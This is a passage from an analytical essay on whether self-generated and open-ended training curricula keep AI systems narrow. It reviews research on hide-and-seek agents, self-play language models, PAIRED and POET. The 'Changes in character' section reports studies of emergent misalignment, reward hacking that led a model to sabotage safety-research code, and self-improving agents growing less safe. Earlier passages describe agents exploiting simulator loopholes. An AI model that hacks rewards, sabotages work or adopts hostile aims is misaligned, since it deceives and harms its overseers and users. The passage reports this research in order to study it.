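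Drexler's reply would be that evolution is the wrong comparison, because it selected whole organisms for survival. Whether that helps depends on the curriculum. Ecoffet and colleagues discuss Tierra, a digital world in which self-copying programs share a common memory and evolve into parasites. The only goals in such worlds are to survive and replicate, so they select for survival, which Drexler says AI development does not do. A generator that picks mazes by regret and trains a single network does not select for survival either, because the agent's reward does not depend on it. The firm could therefore rely on Drexler's argument if it trains one agent on generated houses, but much less if it runs a population of robots in which the winners multiply.

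The evidence on whether people can steer open-ended processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards, much as Drexler hopes. But an attempt to increase honey production produced "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to address. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a more direct test. Researchers would run an open-ended search for a fixed time, copy it into several runs with different random seeds, and measure how far the outcomes diverge. If the firm's runs all ended with much the same skills, the firm would have some basis for predicting what the next run would produce.

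### Which kinds of boundedness follow

If all five premises hold, the argument establishes boundedness in use, because an operator can give a fixed system one job and limit its time, information and permissions, however the system acquired its skills. The conclusion about aims is weaker. Open-ended training *need not* produce unbounded aims, but the developer still has to find out whether a given checkpoint has them. Bounded capability follows only if developers later narrow the product by moving the wanted skills into a smaller system and penalizing every other ability. It does not follow for the agent that comes straight out of the simulator. Drexler does not claim boundedness in training, since he argues that a service can be bounded without it.

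## What systems trained on self-generated tasks learned beyond them

Drexler expects an efficient service to lack abilities far from its job, but the dishwasher firm starts with an agent that nobody has yet made efficient. Experiments offer some guide to what else it might be able to do. Researchers have trained agents and language models on self-generated tasks, then tested them on tasks outside the curriculum. Some hardly improved on those tasks, while others, trained on programming, improved more at mathematics than at programming.

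### Agents in simulated worlds

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls, up to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents that went too far outside the play area received a penalty of 10. No part of the reward was based on the boxes or ramps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of the game, and nobody scored during that time.

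At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders began moving boxes to make a shelter and locking them in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers were using ramps to jump into the shelter. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move.

After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter, although Baker and colleagues had expected the previous stage to be the last. Surfing worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. In the sixth and final phase, the hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

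These skills were unplanned, but they were all ways of winning the game. To test whether they were useful elsewhere, Baker and colleagues trained the agents further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, senses and controls. They compared these agents with agents that started from random weights and with agents previously trained with a simple curiosity reward for reaching situations they had seldom visited.

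| Test | What the agent had to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction From Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
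| Object Counting | Say how many boxes went behind a wall on each side | Slightly worse than the curious agents |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as a random start, but learned slightly more slowly |

The last result is surprising because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse how they perceived the arena but not their skills, which were too entangled with the original game. All the differences were small, and most of the comparisons rest on three training runs. An autocurriculum can therefore produce impressive behaviour in the game used for training but add little to the agent's ability elsewhere, even on tasks that use the same boxes.

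DeepMind got wider transfer by varying the game itself. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), by its Open-Ended Learning Team, describes agents trained in XLand, an earlier version of the simulated world that AdA used. Goals in XLand combine simple conditions, such as being near a certain object or out of an opponent's sight. After playing about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, the final agents earned at least some reward on nearly all the games the team had kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When the agents did not know what to do, they often tried things until something worked.

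Earning some reward is a low standard, and the new games used the same objects and the same kinds of goal as the old ones. Still, XLand is more like the firm's simulator, which has endless houses and chores, than hide-and-seek is. The firm should therefore expect its robot to manage many household tasks that it never practised.

### Language models that practise on programs, games and sums

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model uses text for everything, so what it learns from one kind of exercise can affect how it does any other. It also has broad knowledge before it starts the exercises, which makes it harder to tell what it learned from them.

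Zhao and colleagues trained models on programming exercises that the models generated themselves. Their main model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 percentage points, and that of its coding variant by 15.2. On standard programming benchmarks, the same models gained 3.2 and 5.0 points, about a third as much. Part of the reason may be that mathematics scores had more room to improve, since the coding variant started at 23.9% in mathematics and 56.6% in programming. But models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems chosen by people gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average, which suggests that the effects of the self-generated curriculum spread further beyond programming.

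*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used exercises that look even less like mathematics. A language model played against itself at noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. Over 400 training steps, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Training on Kuhn poker alone produced most of that gain, raising the average to 43.4%. Training the model instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%.

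Liu and colleagues think that the model learned habits of reasoning from the games. They used another language model to look for three such habits in 290 game transcripts and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through a problem case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, as expected, since fewer mathematics problems call for it. These figures are consistent with the habits carrying over from the games to mathematics, but a model that had only become more willing to write out its reasoning might produce similar ones.

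In the system of Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, two copies of a language model take turns to train. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. Nobody supplies the right answers, so the system treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

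$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|.$$

The reward is highest when half the answers agree, and it falls to 0.6 when three or seven out of ten do. The Solver then practises only on questions where three to seven answers agreed. Huang and colleagues tested the trained Solver on mathematics and on general benchmarks, including graduate-level questions from many disciplines.

| Study | Self-generated tasks | Starting model | Tested on | Before | After |
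| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Programming exercises | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 27.5% | 38.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Programming exercises | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Three games | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics, science, general knowledge | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Three games | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics, science, general knowledge | 23.9% | 25.9% |
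| Huang and colleagues | Mathematics questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | General reasoning | 26.3% | 31.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | Mathematics questions | OctoThinker-3B | General reasoning | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The Qwen3 gain in general reasoning is 4.8 points in Huang and colleagues' results table but 7.54 in their abstract, so its size is uncertain. Every row shows some improvement, but the amount depends heavily on the starting model. Liu and colleagues also trained a model that had already learned to reason at length from a stronger one, and it gained only 1.4 points. A leading developer starts with a model that has had far more training than any of these, so the ten-point gains may be a poor guide to its results. Larger models, however, seem to gain more. Zhao and colleagues' coding models gained 7.7 points in mathematics with 3 billion parameters, 15.2 with 7 billion and 22.8 with 14 billion.

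#### How long the improvement lasts

Models trained with the loop in *R-Zero* improved at first and then got worse. The model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round of training, while the one with 4 billion improved for three rounds before its scores dropped sharply. Larger models generally went more rounds before declining.

One likely cause is that the answers became less reliable as the questions became harder. VentureBeat reported that 79% of the system's self-generated answers were correct in the first round but only 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model's answers. By then, training rewarded the Solver for a wrong answer on more than a third of the exercises.

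Self-play can also fail. Without a correction for the two players' different chances of winning, Liu and colleagues' model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 training steps, and its general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%. An operator who wants a limited product cannot rely on such failures to limit it, because developers try to fix them.

#### Wider curricula in 2026

Several later systems apply the method to new material. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that handle pictures as well as text. One role invents a visual idea and a question about it, another writes a program that draws the picture, and a third answers the question. This training improves scores on a wide range of benchmarks that combine images and text. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and reports that they match or exceed strong agents trained on human-supplied questions. *LongZero*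 (2026) applies the method to reasoning over long texts. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended text generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

These systems also suggest that spill-over between tasks is limited. According to *Dr. Zero*, earlier self-training methods often did poorly on open-domain questions because they lacked varied data and tools. Researchers also build separate curricula for different kinds of task, which they would have less reason to do if practice on mathematics or programs improved everything.

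### SIMA 2 and the combination of old and new abilities

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's language model, with further training on gameplay. The team tested it in two games it had not played in training: ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft. In both, its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, SIMA 1. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1.

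Most of the gameplay data came from people, so these results show how far practice in games can carry over but not what a self-generated curriculum adds. In a separate demonstration, the agent learned new skills in an unfamiliar environment, with one Gemini model setting its tasks and another scoring its attempts. The SIMA Team calls this open-ended self-improvement.

The agent also shows how a model's existing abilities can combine with new ones. Without gameplay training, Gemini could read French and Mandarin, but the smaller model succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments and a larger one at 7.0%. The gameplay data contained instructions only in English, yet the finished agent also follows instructions in French and Mandarin. It can also work out that an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji means it should chop down a tree, and a list of the training tasks would include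 none of these abilities.

To preserve such breadth, the developers mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the gameplay, which they found crucial for keeping the model's skills in conversation and reasoning. For the dishwasher firm, a robot built on a general model would probably have many abilities it never learned in the simulator, and the usual training method would protect those abilities.

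### Whether the abilities are new

Much of this improvement may consist of a model becoming more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

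$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any given attempt. It would solve about 2% of the problems with one attempt each, and about 87% with 100 attempts each. If reinforcement learning produces a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, that model solves 50% with either 1 or 100 attempts, which is better than the base model on a single attempt but worse on 100.

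Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better when given a few attempts, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given many. They concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training in such studies was too short and too narrow. The Nvidia researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest where the base model had been weakest. These results can be consistent with the earlier findings, because short training on familiar problems may bring out existing abilities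 while long training on unfamiliar problems adds new ones. An open-ended curriculum aims to provide long training on unfamiliar problems.

The experiments with self-generated tasks support both sides. In *SPIRAL*, the model that had practised all three games won 59.5% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged over six kinds of game. The base model won 18.7%, and it did worse at noughts and crosses than a player who moved at random. But an instruction-tuned version of the model, without this game training, won 57.6%, so ordinary training had brought out nearly as much ability as self-play. The base model probably did badly partly because it had trouble following the rules and format of a game.

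*R-Zero* makes discovery especially difficult because it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. Suppose the Solver gives the same wrong answer four times out of ten, the right answer three times, and three other answers once each. The system marks the wrong answer as correct and keeps the question for training. A correct solution that the model finds only rarely is therefore never rewarded. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the Python interpreter checks the answer, so one right attempt in eight is enough to reinforce the correct solution.

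Hide-and-seek and XLand are clearer cases of new ability because their agents began without a language model's knowledge. For a firm that starts with a pretrained model, the dispute matters mainly for predicting what the curriculum might bring out. If Yue and colleagues are right, the firm can learn a lot about this by giving the original model hundreds of attempts at a task. If *ProRL* is right, that test will miss some of it. But bringing out an old ability can also be dangerous, because a model that finds a security flaw in half its attempts is a very different product from one that finds it once in fifty.

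### Whether the curricula are open-ended at all

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that current AI systems search within a framework supplied by people without extending it. They describe two gaps. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing a lasting new concept, as people did with negative numbers and entropy. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when its benefits may appear only in problems that nobody can yet state.

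They define a useful new concept in terms of description length. Let $L(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a system can find within its search budget, with $L(f)=\infty$ if it finds none. Let $L'(f)$ be the same quantity after the system adds a concept $\pi$, and let $L(\pi)$ be the cost of describing that concept. The concept must pay for itself over a family of tasks $F$:

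$$L(\pi) + \sum_{f\in F} L'(f) < \sum_{f\in F} L(f).$$

The new concept must also let the system solve, within its search budget, some tasks that it could not solve before. Suppose ten tasks each need 50 symbols, and a concept that takes 60 symbols to define reduces each solution to 30. The total falls from 500 to 360, so the concept passes the first test. It passes the second if it also makes an eleventh task solvable. However, adding that eleventh task to $F$ makes the right-hand side infinite, so any concept with a finite definition that makes every task solvable then passes the first test. The comparison of lengths is therefore informative only for tasks that the system could already solve.

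The self-generated curricula fit this criticism fairly well. Zhao and colleagues supplied Python, which was used both to write the exercises and to check them, and Liu and colleagues supplied the rules of the games. The majority vote in *R-Zero* does change with the model, but it became less accurate as the questions got harder, a small example of the verifier gap. An older example is EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

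Cao and Yang demand more than Hughes and colleagues do, because they require a system to invent its own concepts and not just to be novel and learnable to an observer. They concede that DreamCoder, a system that writes programs, already adds reusable functions to its own library, although only within a formal language and a fixed set of tasks. Their broader claim, that no current system could invent the concept of number without exposure to mathematics, rests on a thought experiment. Even if they are right, a fixed framework does not keep a system's abilities close to its job, since all the gains in mathematics from training on programs and poker happened within one.

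### Changes in character

Training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should rule over people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Training on much the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

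People supplied the examples, and the model learned by imitation, so this is not an experiment on self-generated tasks. But reinforcement learning can lead to something similar if the tasks have loopholes. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests and trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. It learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent.

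The same researchers largely eliminated the wider misbehaviour by saying in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting, though the model still cheated. As with the insecure code, what the model learned about itself seems to have depended on the context as well as the act.

This matters for open-ended curricula because they create many tasks that nobody inspects, and agents are good at finding loopholes. In hide-and-seek, some hiders shielded themselves with boxes and left the arena, and others exploited small errors in the simulated physics. Baker and colleagues did not test whether exploiting these loopholes changed the agents' behaviour elsewhere. *R-Zero* also does not measure how earning rewards for wrong answers affects a model's character, but a developer would have good reason to check.

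In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety in systems that improve themselves, including models from Zhao and colleagues. They found that these models generally became less safe after training on exercises they had generated, although the exercises contained nothing about harmful requests. Agents with fixed weights could also get worse as they accumulated memories. For example, a customer service agent that remembered high ratings after refunds started to offer refunds that customers had not asked for. The result for the self-trained models is the most direct evidence that a harmless self-generated curriculum can weaken a model's safeguards. It does not show that the models acquired a lasting goal, since they may only have become more inclined to solve whatever problem they receive.

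Zhao and colleagues had themselves seen a warning sign when their Llama model, while working on an exercise, wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and mentioned several such cases, but they did not measure how often these occurred or make a comparison with the model before training. On its own, this is anecdotal evidence from a small model that sometimes produced strange text.

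### What a narrow curriculum guarantees

A narrow curriculum guarantees narrow abilities only if the system starts without broad knowledge and its inputs and outputs have no use outside the job. AlphaZero met both conditions. A robot trained from scratch on dishwashers alone would come close, although its hands could still do other things. A pretrained language model meets neither condition, and one such model got better at mathematics after training on three-card poker.

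The content of the curriculum still matters, as two experiments show. Zhao and colleagues removed two of their three kinds of programming exercise, so that the model only predicted what a program would output. Huang and colleagues let their Solver practise on all the questions, including those on which its answers agreed too much or too little. Both groups were testing which parts of their systems were useful, but their results also show how much of the improvement fell outside the subject the model practised.

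| Training | Gain in the practised subject | Gain outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues, all exercises | 3.2 points in programming | 10.9 points in mathematics |
| Zhao and colleagues, predicting outputs only | 2.6 points in programming | 4.5 points in mathematics |
| Huang and colleagues, selected questions | 6.5 points in mathematics | 4.8 points in general reasoning |
| Huang and colleagues, all questions | 4.8 points in mathematics | 0.4 points in general reasoning |

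In both cases, the model kept most of its gain in the subject it practised but lost most of its gain elsewhere. Each comparison used one small model, which is too little evidence for a general rule. The results suggest that a developer can influence spill-over through the choice of tasks, and that the loss in the intended skill may be modest. But training only on predicting the output of programs still improved mathematics by 4.5 points, so limiting training to one type of exercise did not prevent spill-over.

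The guarantee is even weaker for a system's aims. Two training sets with much the same insecure code can produce models with very different dispositions, so the firm cannot tell from a list of tasks what a model will pursue. It would also need to know which shortcuts its simulator rewarded and what the instructions implied about them. Betley, MacDiarmid, Shao and their colleagues all studied language models, which have learned from human writing what a cheat or a villain is like. A robot trained only in simulated kitchens has no such characters to imitate, so the evidence gives less reason to fear that breaking the rules in one game would make it hostile in another.

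## Limiting what the curriculum can contain

The dishwasher firm could try to avoid unwanted abilities by never training for them. It would set a limit before training starts and let the curriculum generate itself freely inside that limit, so nobody would have to inspect the tasks one by one. A developer can place such a curriculum cap in at least six places:

- the generator's parameters, meaning the features of a task that the generator may change, such as the layout of a kitchen;
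- the checker's domain, meaning the kinds of result that the training process can score;
- the difficulty of the tasks, for instance a maximum number of plates;
- the computation that the training run may use;
- the information that the tasks and the agent's senses contain;
- the capacity of the model, which depends mainly on the size of its network.

With any of these, the firm can truthfully say that its training is bounded, but their effects on the robot differ greatly.

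### How PAIRED finds hard tasks that have a solution

Many curriculum methods already require a developer to limit which parameters the generator may change. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) called the general problem of setting those parameters automatically "unsupervised environment design". In their maze experiments, the free parameters were the positions of the agent, the goal and the obstacles.

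Simple ways of choosing these positions work badly. A generator that places obstacles at random rarely builds anything like a corridor. A generator that earns reward whenever the agent fails soon walls off the goal completely, which teaches the agent nothing. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, rewards the generator for regret instead, and it trains a second agent to estimate the best possible score in each new maze. The agent that the developer cares about is the protagonist, the second agent is the antagonist, and the network that builds the mazes is the adversary. Each round of training has four steps:

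1. The adversary places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The training process estimates regret from their scores.
4. It adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase regret, and the protagonist to reduce it.

The estimate is

$$\text{regret}(\theta) \approx \max_{\tau^A} U^{\theta}(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\left[U^{\theta}(\tau^P)\right],$$

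where $\theta$ stands for the chosen parameter values, $U^\theta$ for the total discounted reward in the resulting maze, and $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ for attempts by the antagonist and the protagonist. It is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. With invented scores, and a reward that is higher for quicker solutions, four mazes might compare as follows.

| Maze | Antagonist's best score | Protagonist's average score | Regret |
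| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight path | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One detour | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long winding path | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary gets the most reward from the maze with one detour. This is the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist mostly cannot, and the antagonist scores higher there than on the long path because it finishes sooner. Once the protagonist has learned to make detours, regret in that maze falls towards zero and the long path becomes the better choice for the adversary. The mazes therefore get harder without a hand-written schedule.

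Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed to be difficult. PAIRED's agents solved the Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another maze in 18%. Agents trained with the generator that rewarded failure solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. These figures come from only five training runs per method, with ten trials each.

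In theory, if the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response to the protagonist, and the protagonist plays a best response to them, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret over the whole parameter space. Training may not reach this equilibrium in practice. Jiang found that in a car-racing simulator, PAIRED's generator often exploited incidental differences between the protagonist and antagonist and produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist.

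PAIRED can also remove a practical reason for having a difficulty ceiling. In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and Dennis and colleagues at first limited the adversary's strength to a fraction of the robot's. When they lifted the limit, an adversary trained with the older method, which rewards it for the robot's failure, drove the robot's score to zero, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible. The older method needs a ceiling for training to work at all, but PAIRED doesn't, so a developer who uses PAIRED and wants the most capable agent has no reason to keep one.

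### Difficulty ceilings in POET

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) trains a simulated two-legged walker to cross courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained controller, then repeatedly makes small random changes to existing courses, trains a separate controller on each course, and tries the controllers on one another's courses. If a controller from another course beats the current one, it replaces it. POET keeps up to 20 courses at a time, each with its own specialised controller, whereas PAIRED trains one agent to cope with the whole parameter space.

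POET selects courses by the controller's score instead of calculating regret. A course can produce offspring once its controller scores at least 200, and a new course joins the population only if a controller's initial score on it is between 50 and 300. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when a controller reaches the far end and scores at least 230. Dennis and colleagues object that generating many courses and discarding most of them by a hand-chosen threshold wastes computation.

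The range from 50 to 300 limits difficulty relative to what the controllers can currently do, so a course that is too hard today may qualify next week. This helps keep the curriculum going. POET also has fixed maximums of 10 units for the width of a gap, 5 units for the height of a stump, and nine steps for a staircase. Only these maximums eventually stop the tasks from getting harder, which is the kind of cap that matters to the firm. A developer who promises that training tasks will stay "moderately difficult" could mean either kind of limit.

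Capping the difficulty of a curriculum can reduce skill even on tasks below the cap. In one POET run, a controller on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch and never improved on that. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up to get over them. When POET tested the upright walker on the original flat course, it did better than the crouching one. With equal training on flat ground, the upright walker reached a score of 349 and the crouching one 309. A developer who wanted a robot only for flat floors, and so limited the curriculum to flat ground, would have ended up with the crouching walker.

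Limiting the curriculum also doesn't strictly limit an agent's abilities, because an agent can often handle somewhat more than it practised. When Dennis and colleagues tested their maze agents with numbers of obstacles outside the training range, all three training methods still worked, although agents trained with the generator rewarded for their failures did noticeably worse with 50 obstacles.

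### Generators that write environments as code

PAIRED and POET adjust parameters that a person defined. Newer generators write the environment as a computer program. OMNI-EPIC, by Maxence Faldor and others, uses a language model to write code for new simulated tasks, so its task space comes close to the set of all programs. Jiang expects that more universal task spaces could let a system's abilities grow directly with the available computation.

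*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) reports that earlier systems of this kind found individual environments that were new and learnable, but did not arrange them into a sequence that builds on what the agent already knows. Its system builds such a sequence for Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. The system picks a level that the agent solves at least half the time and that has not yet led to a new level the agent solves at least a quarter of the time. A language model reads data on the agent's performance, describes a new level in words, and then turns the description into Python. The code can lay out the terrain, choose the agent's starting equipment, change the combat rules, and set a goal made up of achievements that the game records.

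With this curriculum, the agent's average score in the full game was 17% higher than with the strongest earlier method. It also won some late-game fights that the earlier methods never won. Mitsides and colleagues found that the curriculum improved when a more capable language model wrote it. A cap that depends on which tasks today's language model can propose will therefore loosen whenever the developer upgrades that model.

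The levels are Python programs, but they cover a much narrower range than all possible programs because the Craftax engine runs every level. A level can only combine what the engine simulates, and the agent can only take the actions the game allows. If the engine were an ordinary computer with a network connection, the same method would put almost no limit on what the levels could contain. A developer using a generator that writes code should therefore look for limits in the engine and the agent's available actions, since the programming language imposes almost none.

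The checker also limits the curriculum. Training in Craftax cannot reward an achievement that the game doesn't record, and Zhao and colleagues' coding model could earn no reward for an exercise whose answer the Python interpreter could not check. But this limits only what earns reward, and a model can still improve at other things, as theirs did at mathematics although none of its exercises required any.

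A firm's list of training tasks does not show what its agent practised, because an agent may ignore a task's stated goal. Mitsides and colleagues saw this in Craftax, a game that gives small rewards for things like eating and gathering materials. Without an extra incentive, the agent collected these rewards and ignored the goal of the level, so the researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average score in the full game.

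### Why the number of tasks does not measure their scope

Suppose a generator builds mazes on a 10 by 10 grid, with the start and the goal in fixed cells and exactly 25 walls. Jiang used the same budget of 25 blocks in some experiments. The walls can go in any of the other 98 cells, so the number of layouts is

$$\binom{98}{25} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{23}.$$

A generator building a billion mazes a second would need more than four million years to produce them all. In many of them, walls cut off the goal, but an enormous number are still usable for practice. They all train the same kind of skill, finding a way round walls to a known place.

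Suppose a curriculum has only five tasks: negotiate a lease, find a security flaw in a web server, set a broken wrist, write a eulogy and forecast the price of wheat. It is smaller than the maze curriculum by a factor of more than $10^{22}$, but a system that learned to do all five well would be far less bounded than any system that only solves mazes.

Small changes to the generator also show that the number of layouts doesn't determine what the agent has to learn. Allowing 33 walls instead of 25 increases the number of layouts roughly a thousandfold, but the agent needs the same skill. Suppose the developer instead keeps 25 walls and adds a sign with one of a thousand questions in English, and the exit opens only for a correct answer. The number again grows a thousandfold, but now the agent also has to learn to read and to acquire the knowledge to answer the questions.

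The number of possible tasks in a curriculum, whether a thousand or a billion, is weak evidence of whether the product will be narrow. It is more useful to know what the free parameters can change. Parameters that change the circumstances of one job, such as the positions of walls, add little breadth however many values they can take, but a single parameter that changes what counts as success can add a great deal. The fixed parts of the set-up matter too, since an agent that cannot see letters cannot learn from a sign in English.

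### Budgets, information and small networks

A limit on computation is attractive because computation is easy to measure. Each POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, and a developer could have stopped it after five. But how much skill a system gains from a given amount of computation depends on the training method. Wang and colleagues compared POET with a simpler curriculum that started on flat ground and moved step by step towards one of the courses POET had solved. With as much training as POET had used to reach that course, the simpler curriculum often managed the easier targets but fell well short of the harder ones. When they switched off the exchange of controllers between courses, three more runs of POET solved none of the courses in the most difficult class.

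A compute cap therefore limits ability only for a given training method, and developers keep finding better ones. If the firm starts from a pretrained model, a cap on household training also leaves out the much larger amount of compute already used to teach the model to read and write code.

Limits on information and capacity can be far stricter, as POET's walker shows. Its controller is a network with about 2,800 weights. It receives 24 numbers, of which ten are distances to nearby surfaces and the rest describe the walker's body, and it returns four numbers that drive the hips and knees. No obstacle course could teach it history, because neither the inputs nor the simulator contain any and the network could store almost none of it.

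The firm cannot go nearly so far, because its robot has to recognise a glass behind a saucepan, which takes a camera and a much larger neural network. It could still leave out a microphone, a network connection and all text. Reducing the size of the neural network is a cruder measure. This does eventually stop learning, and limited size helped to stop it in AdA, but the developer cannot choose what a small network will fail to learn. The network may fail to learn how to handle wine glasses and still learn something the firm would rather exclude.

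### The two-gate rule

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show how to derive a mathematical guarantee from a cap on capacity. They study systems that repeatedly modify themselves, for example by enlarging a network, adding a tool or changing the training algorithm. They measure capacity by the VC dimension of a family of prediction rules, which is the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way. A family with a high VC dimension can fit almost any small set of data, including the mistakes in it, so a good fit is weak evidence that a rule will work on new data.

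One example is a learner that labels numbers between −1 and 1 as plus or minus, using the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line and changes sign at most once, so it can label any two points in all four ways but can never label three points plus, minus, plus. In general, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points the learner can label in every possible way, is $d+1$. If the learner can raise the degree by one whenever this improves its score on the data it has, then with 20 examples it can reach degree 19 and fit all of them perfectly. It can do this even if the labels were chosen by tossing a coin, in which case the polynomial can't predict new labels better than chance. Changing the training algorithm while keeping the degree fixed is less risky in this respect, because it changes how the learner searches the family of polynomials but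 not the family itself.

According to the first theorem, the system can be guaranteed to learn from a finite amount of data, whatever distribution the data come from, if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. Capping the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough, because a family that contains a single rule has a VC dimension of zero, but infinitely many such families combined can have an infinite VC dimension.

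The two-gate rule keeps a system on the right side of this boundary. It accepts a change only if the change passes both gates:

- The validation gate requires the error on held-out data to fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$.
- The capacity gate requires the new family of rules to lie inside a reference family, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most $K$.

Here $\tau$ is the margin of real improvement that the developer requires, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any rule in the reference family. The old version's true error may be $\varepsilon$ lower than measured, and the new version's may be $\varepsilon$ higher, so subtracting both from the measured improvement must leave $\tau$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ are each one percentage point, a change must reduce measured error by three points, and true error then falls by at least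 one.

The second theorem states that, with high probability, every accepted change lowers true error by at least $\tau$ and the final rule is close to the best in its family. The possible excess error shrinks roughly with $\sqrt{K/m}$ for $m$ training examples, so a higher cap requires more data. The acceptance rule also limits the number of changes. If true error starts at 30% and the best rule in the reference family has 10% error, a margin of one point allows at most 20 accepted changes. A self-improving system under this acceptance rule must therefore eventually stop changing unless somebody raises the cap or alters the task.

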